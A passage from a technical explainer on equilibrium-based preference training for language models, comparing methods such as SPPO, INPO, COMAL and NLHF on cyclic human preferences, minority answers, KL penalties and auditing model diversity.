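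The proposed fix, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), adds a stabilising term and a second policy, called the explorer. The stabilising term raises the probability of the policy's own recent answers, which keeps each policy close to the previous one. The explorer generates the kinds of answers on which existing comparisons constrain the current policy least. These changes remove the exponential dependence. The guarantee applies to a uniform mixture of all the policies or to the best of them, not to the final one. It also requires on the order of t³ comparisons in round t, or about a million in round 100. For language models, Nan and colleagues use a lighter version, DENPO, with a simple substitute for the explorer.

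### Games with more players, or with turns

The methods so far look for an equilibrium of the two-player game in different ways. Two other methods change the game, which also changes what the solution means when preferences cycle.

Suppose 40% of people rank a over b over c, 35% rank b over c over a, and 25% rank c over a over b. Then 65% prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a.

| Method | a | b | c |
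|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all pairs compared equally, tiny penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two-player equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other responds. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train a Leader that answers the prompt and a Follower that sees the answer and tries to beat it. Answer a gets 40% of the votes against its best reply, b gets 35% and c gets 25%, so the Leader always gives a. The Follower replies to a with c, to c with b, and to b with a. A user who keeps asking for another version therefore sees every answer in the cycle within three tries.

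This suits a product in which people can reject a first attempt. The Leader alone lacks the main guarantee of a maximal lottery, since a rival that always answers c would beat it 60% of the time. Because the Leader gives a single answer, the disagreement shows up only through the Follower. With penalties on both players, the solution is unique. Pásztor and colleagues report that on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently beat RLHF and NLHF baselines, while the Leader did about as well as the NLHF policy, so the advantage came from the second attempt.

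*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) extends the game to n players. Each policy's answer competes against those of n − 1 others, and at equilibrium each player wins 1/n of the time. In this game, it may not be an equilibrium for every player to give the Condorcet winner. Suppose 49% of people want a left-wing answer, 49% a right-wing one and 2% a centrist one, and the left- and right-wing voters all rank the centrist answer second. The centrist answer beats each of the others by 51 to 49. But if three players all give it, each wins a third of the votes, and any one of them could win 49% by switching to the left-wing answer.

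The MNPO algorithm itself is more conventional. Its basic update averages pairwise win rates over the opponents, which reduces to two-player self-play when all the players have the same policy. It would therefore have the same 50–20–30 equilibrium in the example above, and the convergence argument would again apply to the average policy. In practice the opponents are earlier versions of the model, so the extra players mainly steady the training and don't represent different groups of people.

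### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Target | Policy the guarantee covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | maximal lottery | average of all rounds | final policy can circle |
| INPO | regularised equilibrium | last | tiny steps, poor exploration |
| COMAL | maximal lottery | last | some equilibrium must use every answer |
| EGPO | regularised equilibrium; maximal lottery approximately | last | step shrinks with the number of answers |
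| Proximal point | regularised equilibrium | last, with high probability | conditions on the parameters |
| ENPO | regularised equilibrium | best, or mixture of all | very many comparisons |

INPO is a sensible starting point because it needs only one label per pair and has a simple loss. If the fixed reference policy limits the model's improvement, COMAL is a small step up from INPO, adding little more than a periodic reset of that policy. Nash Prox is worth trying when training is unstable, though it requires storing one more model. Compute requirements may rule out some of the other methods. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours with the existing implementations. For Nash-MD, the bottleneck was sampling from the mixture of two models.

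### Whether handling cycles caused the gains

The next table gives a main result for each method tested on a language model. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 prompts on which a judge compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Its scores here are corrected for answer length.

| Method | Base model | Training judge | Could its majorities cycle? | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
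| SPPO | Mistral-7B | PairRM | yes | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-Turbo | 28.5%, iterative DPO 22.3% |
| COMAL | Qwen2.5-7B | average of two reward models | no | training judge | beats INPO 57.9% of the time |
| EGPO | Gemma-2-2B | fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | possibly | training judge | beats Nash-MD 53–56% of the time |
| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | pairwise Gemma-2-2B | yes | Gemma-3-27B | beats online DPO 53.4% of the time |
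| DENPO | Llama-3-8B | one reward model | no | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-Turbo | 47.9%, INPO 45.8% |
| MNPO | Gemma-2-9B | one reward model | no | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-5-mini | 57.3%, INPO 56.1% |

A single reward model cannot express a cycle, but COMAL's judge is a less obvious case. It averaged the predictions of two reward models, to imitate disagreement among annotators. If the first scores y above y′ by d₁ and the second by d₂, the judge prefers y when

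$$\tfrac12\sigma(d_1) + \tfrac12\sigma(d_2) > \tfrac12, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad d_1 + d_2 > 0.$$

The judge always picks the answer with the higher total score, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, ordinary RLHF on the sum of the two rewards would have had the same target as COMAL.

Equilibrium methods can therefore do better for reasons unrelated to cycles, and the gains can be considerable. In experiments by Nan and colleagues, INPO scored 45.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while XPO, a form of online DPO with an exploration term, scored 40.8%. Both learned from the same reward model. The five-point gap could come from their different losses or from where they sample answers.

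Resampling answers during training also has a large effect. On Llama-3, Liu and colleagues compared IPO trained once on answers from the original model with IPO that resampled answers from the updated policy in each of six rounds. Both versions covered the same prompts once, and the resampled version won 79% of comparisons. COMAL won 60% against the resampled version, but it had trained for 18 rounds instead of 6 and had tightened its penalty partway through. The Qwen2.5 runs are a fairer test because every method used the same penalty settings, and COMAL's win rate there was lower, at 57%.

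Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO ended at 22.3%, but a public model that the company Snorkel trained with iterative DPO, on the same prompts and with PairRM as judge, reached 26.4%. That four-point gap is about twice SPPO's lead over the Snorkel model. DENPO scored 44.3% at INPO's default settings, slightly below INPO. It overtook default INPO only with steps four or eight times larger and a weaker penalty. INPO collapsed to 26.8% with the largest steps. The collapse is convincing because each setting was run three times, but it suggests that DENPO's gain comes from stability at least as much as from exploration.

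Results also change with the judge. PairRM rated the final IPO policy above the final SPPO policy, even though SPPO was trained on a game whose payoffs came from PairRM. Wu and colleagues suggest that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers, which is plausible, since IPO's answers were 28% longer. When GPT-4 replaced the training judge, COMAL led on AlpacaEval for Llama-3, but resampled IPO was slightly ahead for Qwen2.5. Resampled IPO also led for both models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The MNPO paper reports an Arena-Hard score of 52.3% for its 9-billion-parameter model and 41.4% for GPT-5, which is a good reason not to treat these scores as measures of general quality.

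Chat benchmarks are a poor test of an equilibrium because the opponent is fixed. In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, if the opponent always answers "red", the maximal lottery wins half its comparisons and a model that always answers "green" wins two thirds. A perfect equilibrium policy would therefore score lower than one that exploits the opponent. Head-to-head results avoid this problem, but researchers can misread them too. Zhou and colleagues call their judge's preferences non-transitive because a rival method, magnetic preference optimization, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy yet beat Nash-MD directly. But both methods beat the reference policy, so the three policies do not form a cycle.

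To isolate the effect of cycles, a researcher could train two policies with the same prompts, sampling and loss. One would learn from a preference model, and the other from the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit that model's predictions. People would compare the two policies on prompts where human majorities are known to cycle. None of the main comparisons above does this. The closest is Zhang and co-authors' test, described earlier, of their general preference model against a reward model. The general model gave lower win rates after a correction for length.

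A smaller ablation in the SPPO paper also gives little support to the idea that cycles matter. Detecting a cycle requires comparing an answer against several different opponents, yet estimating win rates from two sampled answers instead of five barely changed SPPO's final score (28.3% versus 28.5%). The Nash Prox experiments used a judge that could represent cyclic preferences, and online DPO still beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons, although DPO assumes Bradley–Terry scores and online IPO aims at the equilibrium.

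There is little evidence of industrial use. These experiments used open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters, and none tested a deployed commercial system. Hugging Face's open-source training library, TRL, includes an implementation of Nash-MD, so developers can try it easily. A Google DeepMind researcher co-wrote the proximal-point paper, but that doesn't show what the company uses in its products. Wu, Huang and colleagues list InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as widely deployed systems produced by reward-based training. Leading laboratories publish few details of their current post-training, so some may use equilibrium methods without saying so.

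## Checking whether disagreement survives in the trained model

Win rates are a poor guide to whether a trained model still reflects human disagreement. Suppose 51% of people prefer one of two answers. A model that always gives that answer wins only 50.5% of its comparisons against a model that divides its answers 51 to 49, even though it never gives the minority's answer. To check for disagreement, a developer has to decide beforehand how a model that reflects disagreement should answer, then look at the answers the trained model gives.

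### Four meanings of "plural"

People who call a model plural may have any of these standards in mind:

| Standard | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Variety | gives more than one answer with positive probability |
| Proportional shares | gives each answer as often as people favour it |
| Acceptability | gives every group something it accepts, perhaps among several samples |
| Stated disagreement | describes how people disagree when the prompt calls for it |

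A model can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. For example, a model that always gives the same balanced summary of a debate has no variety in its answers, but it states the disagreement better than a model that picks a side at random.

Proportional shares also satisfy fewer users on average than always giving the majority's answer. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, proportional shares give a random user the answer they prefer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while the majority's answer is the one they prefer 60% of the time. A developer could reasonably choose the majority's answer for a single prompt, but that choice is harder to defend if the same people are in the minority on every prompt, because they never get the answer they prefer.

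### When the equilibrium mixes answers

Without ties or a KL penalty, the NLHF equilibrium mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues also show that such a mixture gives positive probability to at least three answers.

If there is a Condorcet winner, an equilibrium policy always gives it, because any other policy would lose to it.

Suppose an equilibrium policy always gives one answer, y. Then y wins at least half its comparisons against every other answer. Since there are no ties, y wins more than half, so it is a Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium must therefore be a mixture.

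Finally, a mixture needs at least three answers. If a policy gives only a and b, and a majority prefers a, then a rival that always gives a will beat the policy, because it ties against a and wins against b.

A mixture therefore requires a cycle. Without a Condorcet winner, every answer loses to some other answer, so if you keep moving from each answer to one that beats it, you eventually return to an answer you have already visited. But a cycle doesn't guarantee a mixture, since another answer may beat everything in the cycle.

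With only two answers there can be no cycle, so a 51 to 49 split leaves the minority's answer with no probability. The same happens with more answers when one of them, called a Condorcet winner, beats each of the others by 51 to 49. Liu and colleagues still expect mixtures of answers to be common because they expect Condorcet winners to be rare, and they describe this as NLHF preserving minority preferences.

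Their theorem guarantees variety, which is a weaker property than the phrase "preserving minority preferences" suggests. Take three groups of equal size with these rankings:

| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | c | a | b |
| 2 | b | c | d | a |
| 3 | a | b | c | d |

Every majority is 2 to 1, and the majorities are the same as in one of Liu and colleagues' examples. In the only equilibrium, a, b and c each have probability 1/3 and d has probability 0, even though nobody ranks c first and a third of people rank d first. If people accept only their top two answers, group 1 gets an acceptable answer a third of the time, and each of the other groups gets one two thirds of the time.

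Liu and colleagues also suggest that NLHF could preserve preferences for every response, because the Smith set may contain all the responses when there are many. All four answers here are in the Smith set, but d still gets zero probability.

### What a KL penalty adds

A KL penalty keeps some of the minority's answer, and for two answers there is an exact formula for how much. Let a share ½ + d of people prefer a to b, and let the policy give b with probability p. Against this policy, a wins ½ + dp of its comparisons and b wins ½ − d(1 − p). The difference is d, whatever p is. Putting it into the formula for the regularised equilibrium gives

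$$\frac{\pi^*_\tau(a)}{\pi^*_\tau(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp(d/\tau)$$

The formula also holds for two positions that could each be expressed in many different texts, as long as people care only about the position. In RLHF, the exponent is the difference between the two scores, divided by β. This table gives the probability of the majority's answer when the reference policy gives both answers equally often.

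| Method | 51–49 split | 60–40 | 75–25 | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, τ = 0.25 | 51% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| NLHF, τ = 0.1 | 52% | 73% | 92% | 99% |
| NLHF, τ = 0.01 | 73% | over 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 51% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% | 100% |

At β = 1, RLHF reproduces every vote split exactly, because the fitted score difference equals the log-odds of the votes. NLHF can come close for narrow majorities with τ = 0.25, but at that setting it gives, 12% of the time, an answer that nobody prefers.

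Near an even split, the log-odds of the votes are about 4d, so a penalty weight of τ in NLHF has roughly the same effect as β = 4τ in RLHF. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 for NLHF, which corresponds to a β of about 0.03, a weaker penalty than the 0.05 they used for RLHF.

Developers can't simply raise the penalty until the model's answers match the split in people's preferences, because the reference policy's odds scale the trained model's odds. If the reference policy gives the majority's answer 10% of the time, training on a 60–40 split at τ = 0.25 raises that to only 14%. At τ = 0.01, it rises to 99.96%. A penalty weak enough to overcome the reference policy's bias also nearly eliminates the minority's answer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same dilemma for RLHF, where a lower penalty weight makes output less diverse and a higher one keeps the model close to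 the original, which is less well aligned with people's preferences.

### A population of three types

Munos and colleagues argue for diversity using a population of three types of people. Each type has a preference about one pair of answers and is indifferent about the other two. If the types are equally common, majorities prefer b to a, a to c, and c to b, and the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. The right-hand column shows what happens when type 1 becomes less common.

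| | Equal types | Fewer of type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, prefers b to a | 33% | 23% |
| Type 2, prefers a to c | 33% | 38% |
| Type 3, prefers c to b | 33% | 38% |
| Equilibrium probability of a | 33% | 38% |
| Equilibrium probability of b | 33% | 38% |
| Equilibrium probability of c | 33% | 23% |

A reward model fitted to the second population scores *a* highest, so a model trained using RLHF with a negligible penalty always answers *a*. If type 1 were slightly more common than the others, it would always answer *b*. The equilibrium changes gradually between the two cases. This stability is useful when the developer knows only roughly who the users are, but an earlier example showed that it doesn't extend to every population.

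The example is weaker evidence that the equilibrium represents people. As type 1 shrinks, b does worse against both other answers, yet its probability rises from 33% to 38%. The probability of c falls, although more people now prefer c to b. As in the choice problem used to test SPO, each answer's probability equals the share of people with no opinion about it. Type 1 has no opinion about c, so c's probability falls as type 1 shrinks.

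Shares like these make sense as a defence against a rival policy. The equilibrium must include some c to beat a rival that always gives b, but less c when b is a weaker threat. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes guarding against the worst possible opponent as a pessimistic goal that may not suit generative models. Users don't normally play against the model, so they gain little from this protection.

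### Why no payoff guarantees the right shares

The standard payoff doesn't produce proportional shares, and Shi and colleagues proved that no payoff that is a smooth function of people's pairwise preferences can do so in general.

Their target comes from the Bradley–Terry model and gives each answer y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If people prefer a to b by 60 to 40, a model that matches the target produces a and b in the ratio 60 to 40. RLHF with a uniform reference policy reaches this target at β = 1, and a modified version of RLHF can also reach it.

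The target probabilities of the n answers are π₁, …, πₙ. Shi and colleagues assume that the game's payoff for answer i against a different answer j is f(πᵢ/πⱼ) for some smooth function f, and that the payoff for identical answers is a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on the target or on n. Under Bradley–Terry, any smooth function of people's pairwise preferences has this form.

If the target is the game's only solution, it must earn the same amount, t, against every answer j:

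$$C\,\pi_j + \sum_{i \ne j} \pi_i\, f(\pi_i/\pi_j) = t$$

Shi and colleagues raise one target probability slightly, lower another by the same amount, and compare the condition before and after. The resulting equation leaves only functions of the form

$$f(x) = A\log x + B + \frac{D}{x}$$

Substituting this into the condition produces a term −A log πⱼ and a term (C − B + (n − 1)D) πⱼ. The total must be the same for every j, whatever the target is, so A must be zero. The bracket must also be zero for every n, so D = 0 and C = B. Every payoff is then the same constant, so every policy is a solution and nothing steers the model towards the target.

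If the payoff may depend on n, a solution exists. Shi and colleagues give one with a payoff of −πⱼ/πᵢ for different answers and n − 1 for identical ones. For a 60–40 target, the first player's payoffs are:

| First player | Opponent gives a | Opponent gives b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −0.67 |
| b | −1.5 | 1 |

Giving answer a 60% of the time earns an average of zero against either answer, as required. But the first player now gains by matching the opponent's answer, which has little to do with which answer people like. For a language model, the number of possible answers, n, is also enormous and usually unknown. This payoff might work for a fixed list of, say, five candidate answers, where n is known. But a developer who knew the target distribution well enough to compute the payoffs could usually just sample from it.

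The theorem covers games without a KL penalty and requires one payoff to work for every target. It doesn't rule out a payoff that gets the shares approximately right for some populations, or methods that aren't games of this kind.

Pairwise votes also don't always determine how many people rank each option first, and no training method can recover that missing information. Suppose half of people rank a over b over c, and the other half rank c over b over a. In a second population, half rank b over a over c, and the other half rank c over a over b. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but a is the first choice of half the first population and of nobody in the second. A method that receives only the pairwise shares must treat the two populations alike. Shi and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to define matching shares for preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.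 If a developer wants shares proportional to first choices, part of the solution is to ask people for their first choices.

### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn a mixture from cyclic votes. They started with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, in the version without instruction tuning. Every training example had the same prompt, a request for a favourite colour from red, green and blue.

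For each comparison, the researchers drew two different colours at random, then one person from a simulated population, and recorded which colour that person preferred. They made 2,048 comparisons for each population. They trained one copy of the model through standard RLHF, using a reward model, and another through SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues.

For the cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, the SPO model gave each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF model almost always gave one colour, which happened to be green. With the earlier population of five voters, where blue is the Condorcet winner, the SPO model gave blue nearly every time. Both SPO results match the theorem on when equilibria mix.

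An even mixture is weak evidence that the proportions came from the votes, because any process that pushed the three colours towards equal probability would produce the same result. A cycle with unequal equilibrium shares, such as the 57%, 14% and 29% in the earlier worked example, would be more informative. The test would need enough votes, because with 2,048 comparisons of Ana, Bob and Carla's colours, sampling error typically moves each equilibrium share by about 3 percentage points.

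The task was also much easier than ordinary fine-tuning because it had only three one-word answers, so a model could sample each one many times and compare all the pairs. An ordinary prompt has too many possible answers for training to sample them all. Self-play on a larger model may also circle the equilibrium instead of settling on a steady mixture.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences depend on context. An answer that suits a comedy show may be wrong at work, so even the right mixture for the whole population can be wrong in most situations where people use the model.

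### Diversity on real prompts

Researchers have rarely measured diversity after equilibrium training on ordinary prompts. *Diverse Preference Optimization* argues more broadly that evaluations of language models usually measure the quality of answers but not whether the range of answers has collapsed.

One exception is *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which adds a penalty that SPPO lacks for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 28.5% to 35.4% on Mistral-7B and from 38.8% to 43.7% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The penalised models also gave more diverse answers than the SPPO models, so in these experiments greater diversity did not lower benchmark scores.

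Tang and colleagues measured diversity with self-BLEU, which checks how many short word sequences in one answer also appear in the model's other answers. It compares only wording, so two paraphrases of the same opinion can look diverse, while "the policy is fair" and "the policy is unfair" look nearly identical. The extra diversity also came from a pull towards the original model, so it may reflect that model's training text more than the human preferences that guided the fine-tuning.

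The study compared different penalties, and the choice greatly affects how often the trained model gives minority answers. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the usual penalty, the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), never exceeds log 2, even when the trained policy drops one answer completely. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), grows without limit as the trained policy's probability of giving either answer approaches zero. For a 60–40 split at τ = 0.01, the equilibrium gives the minority's answer 4.8% of the time with the forward penalty and 0.005% with the reverse.

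A developer who wants to keep minority answers should consider the forward penalty. It still doesn't produce proportional shares, because how much of a minority answer it preserves depends on how often the reference policy gave that answer. Tang and colleagues got their largest improvement on Mistral-7B by combining the two penalties. They also found that a stronger forward penalty made answers shorter, and that the reverse penalty improved win rates before the correction for length.

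### Several samples for one user

Acceptability is easier to achieve when users can choose among several answers. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that offers k answers and lets the user pick a favourite. They ask how often a random user likes at least one of the k answers as much as a rival model's single answer.

With one answer, the NLHF policy guarantees a win rate of at least one half against any rival, which is the best possible guarantee. Cai and Zheng prove that, for any k, there are populations for which k samples from the policy can't guarantee noticeably more than that. In the 51–49 split, for example, if the penalty is negligible, five samples from the policy are five copies of the majority's answer, so a rival that gives the minority's answer still wins 49% of the time.

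Other policies can guarantee k/(k + 1), or 83% with five samples, and no method can guarantee more in general. The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, who each submit one answer and win if a random user likes theirs best. When all the players use the same equilibrium policy, each wins 1/(k + 1) of the time, and none can do better by switching. A rival facing k samples from that policy therefore wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

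The best shares for this purpose are closer to equal than proportional shares would be. With a 60–40 split, two samples, and identical answers counted as acceptable, the best policy gives the majority's answer 55% of the time and the minority's 45%. No rival can then win more than 12% of the time, whereas a rival could win 40% against a policy that always gave the majority's answer. With five samples, the best shares are 52% and 48%. The shares move towards equal as the number of samples grows because a second copy of the majority's answer doesn't help a user who wanted the other one.

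The guarantee covers the population as a whole, so it can hold even when a small group finds nothing they like. If more than a sixth of people rank an answer first, a policy that meets the guarantee with five samples must sometimes give that answer. But the policy could still give a tenth of the population nothing they like.

### Answers that describe the disagreement

A single answer can also set out both sides of a dispute, but whether training favours such an answer depends on how the population divides. Suppose 60% of people rank an answer that takes their own side first, a balanced summary second, and an answer that takes the other side last. The remaining 40% have the reverse ranking. The majority's one-sided answer beats both of the others by 60 to 40, so the equilibrium never gives the summary. RLHF with a small penalty also favours the majority's answer.

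Suppose there are three sides, with 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, and everyone ranks the summary second. No side has a majority, so the summary beats each one-sided answer and the equilibrium always gives the summary. A test for variety would count this model as collapsed, although most people might think it handled the disagreement well.

These examples concern the model's default answers. A model that always gives the majority's answer may still describe the dispute accurately when a user asks. That request is a different prompt, and people who disagree about the issue may agree on what a good description looks like.

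### A checklist for auditing a model

1. Choose some prompts where direct votes show a cycle, some with a clear majority and minority, and some where nearly everyone agrees. If the model gives conflicting answers to the last kind, that is probably an error.

2. Ask people for their first choices as well as their pairwise preferences, and record any group memberships that matter. Pairwise votes alone can't show how many people rank an answer first.

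3. Sample the model with the settings that users will have. A low sampling temperature, which favours likely words, can remove a mixture that training produced. For one-word answers with shares of 57%, 29% and 14%, a temperature of 0.5 gives 76%, 19% and 5%, and a temperature of zero always gives the first.

4. Take enough samples. About 60 per prompt give a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives 5% of the time. Estimating a share to within 5 percentage points takes about 400.

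5. Sort the answers by the position they take, and ask people to check the sorting. Word overlap is not a substitute.

6. Run the same test on the reference policy and on several versions of the model saved during training. If the shares match the reference policy's, they probably came from it. If they keep changing between saved versions, training may be circling the equilibrium.

7. Compare the preference model's predictions with fresh human votes on the same pairs. A mixture can be a correct equilibrium of incorrect predictions.

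8. Change the votes and train again, on a small model if necessary. A lopsided cycle works best, because reversing one majority or changing its size should move the shares by a predictable amount. If the shares don't move, the model's variety has some source other than people's judgments.

9. Show people from each group one sample, then several, and record how many find at least one acceptable. Report the result for the worst-off group as well as the average.

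10. Ask the model what people disagree about and roughly how they divide, then compare its description with the votes.

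## Choosing between equilibrium training and other ways to handle disagreement

NLHF accounts for how many people prefer each answer, but not how much they care or who they are. It therefore suits a developer who has only anonymous comparisons and must serve everyone with the same policy. With only those comparisons, no method has a better worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction. Developers who know more about their users, or who want minorities to get a fixed share of the answers, can often do better with another method.

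### The worst-case loss of average utility

The guarantee comes from Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer, and write W(π) for the average utility of a policy. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest:

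$$\mathrm{dist} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(\pi_{\text{method}})}$$

A distortion of 2 means that some populations get only half the utility they could have had.

Each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model of their own. They prefer y to y′ with probability σ(κ[u(y) − u(y′)]), where the noise parameter κ is the same for everyone and a higher κ means more reliable choices. Someone who picks the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time has a κ of about 4.6. The distortion of NLHF is then

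$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

or about κ/2 when κ is large. At κ = 4.6 it is 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best achievable average.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let m = 2σ(κ) − 1, the margin by which a person prefers the best possible answer to the worst. The logistic curve is steepest at zero and then flattens, so a person's margin for an answer with utility u over one with utility v is at most (κ/2)u − mv. The equilibrium policy loses to no rival, including the policy π* with the highest average utility. Averaging over people and answers gives

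$$0 \le \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,W(\pi_{\text{NLHF}}) - m\,W(\pi^*)$$

so the ratio of the two averages is at most κ/(2m), which equals D(κ).

| Method | No KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | D(κ) | D(κ) |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about κ for large κ, at most D(κ)² | can grow exponentially with κ |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D(κ) | at least D(κ) |

The constraint here is a fixed limit on the KL divergence. With a KL penalty instead, the NLHF guarantee still holds against every policy that stays at least as close to the reference policy as the NLHF policy does. RLHF's distortion has no limit if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently.

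A KL constraint can hurt RLHF, as in this example with three answers and κ = 4.6. For 96% of people, c has utility 1, a has 0.22 and b has 0. For the other 4%, b has utility 1, and a and c have 0. The average utility is 0.21 for a and only 0.04 for b, and a wins 70% of its comparisons with b. But b wins 4.9% of its comparisons with c, while a wins only 4.6%, so the reward model scores b above a if 99% of the answers drawn for comparison are c. This does no harm if the policy can give c, but if the reference policy almost never gives c, the constraint rules it out, and RLHF chooses b where NLHF chooses a.

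The exponential bound depends on this kind of mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model can give. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how badly RLHF can perform when both come from the reference policy, a case closer to common practice. Developers who reuse comparisons of another model's answers have more reason to worry about the bound.

The NLHF guarantee is vacuous if people always choose the answer with the higher utility, because κ is then infinite. It also requires different people's utilities to be comparable on one scale. Because it concerns the worst case, it doesn't show that NLHF serves a typical population better than RLHF does.

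### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

In the earlier example of the college-admissions chatbot that learned to mention the Pell Grant less, suppose 70% of users come from richer families. They get utility 0.2 from an answer that leaves the grant out and 0 from one that mentions it. The other 30% get utility 1 from an answer that mentions the grant and 0 from one that leaves it out. Average utility is then 0.30 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 0.14 if it doesn't.

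At κ = 4.6, the richer users choose the answer without the grant 71% of the time, and the poorer users choose the answer with the grant 99% of the time. Overall, the answer without the grant wins 50.3% of comparisons. With a negligible KL penalty, both RLHF and NLHF will always give that answer, and users get less than half the average utility they could have had.

One comparison per person can't reveal this. The votes would also split 50.3 to 49.7 if all users were nearly indifferent and slightly preferred to leave the grant out, in which case leaving it out would be the right choice. The general lower bound uses the same idea with many answers. A small minority values one answer highly, everyone else slightly prefers the rest, and every comparison splits evenly, so no method can find the valuable answer except by luck. In a related result, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*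 (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no estimator that minimises an average loss over the data can consistently measure how much people's preferences vary.

Asking each user twice would distinguish the two populations, because 71% of users in the first would give the same verdict both times, compared with 50% in the second. The developer would have to record which labels came from the same person, and would also need a different training method. Even with two or more comparisons per person, the lower bound still applies to RLHF, NLHF and any other method that rarely picks a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to every other by majority. In the chatbot example, the answer that mentions the grant is a Condorcet loser, so a method has to overrule a majority to choose it.

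Two comparisons are not always enough. If each person compares the same pair d times, a developer can estimate the population averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵈ, where p is a person's chance of preferring the first answer. Those d numbers don't determine the average of log(p/(1 − p)), which the gap in average utility depends on. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove that the number of repeats a developer must be able to collect grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility. One of their algorithms draws the number of repeats at random and needs only a few on average, between 1 and 2.24 in one set of simulations. But the repeats must be independent, and people who see the same pair twice in a row will probably remember their first choice.

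Stronger assumptions reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the developer can find two answers that differ in any chosen combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, because choices on other pairs show how strong the preferences are. One comparison isn't enough to measure inequality, because if half the population wants the exact opposite of what the other half wants, every pair splits evenly, whatever they disagree about. Two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences, and so does a single comparison in which people also indicate whether their preference is strong, as annotators often do already. However, the model gives everyone's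 preferences the same overall strength, so it doesn't account for some people caring more than others.

Pairwise comparisons can't capture some priorities. Flanigan and Si (2026) explain in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that what proportionality or equal treatment requires in one case can depend on what happens in others. They also find that letting people say they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

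### Reward ensembles

A developer can keep reward models but use several. Halpern and colleagues' survey summarises a 2025 method that four of them developed, which adjusts an ensemble of reward models until it matches the votes on each pair. If 60% of people prefer a to b, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score a above b. The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward model, and the system can pick one at random for each conversation. With a 60–40 split, users get the minority's answer 40% of the time.

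An ensemble of reward models can express a cycle even though no single model in it can. For example, three equally weighted models with the rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla reproduce their cycle exactly. But an ensemble, like a group of people with consistent individual preferences, cannot match three majorities of 75% around a cycle.

The ensemble can be small. Reward models for 25 randomly chosen people would typically match each vote share to within 10 percentage points. Training can be done without knowing who gave which label, but it does need reliable vote shares, which require several labels per pair or a good preference model. The main drawback is having to train and store several policies.

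Since pairwise votes don't always determine first choices, two ensembles that match the same votes could give users very different answers.

### Population-proportional learning

Kihyun Kim and co-authors proposed a method in 2025 that aims at first choices directly. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to each rival, so the share of such people can't exceed the answer's lowest win rate. The basic rule makes each answer's probability proportional to this upper limit:

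$$\pi(y) \propto \min_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z)$$

When people split 60–40 between two answers, the rule gives the more popular one 60% of the time and the other 40%. It also handles cycles, because it uses the votes on each pair. In the earlier population, where 40% rank a over b over c, 35% rank b over c over a, and 25% rank c over a over b, the lowest win rates of a, b and c are 40%, 35% and 25%. The rule therefore gives each answer as often as people rank it first, whereas the equilibrium gives a, b and c 50%, 20% and 30% of the time.

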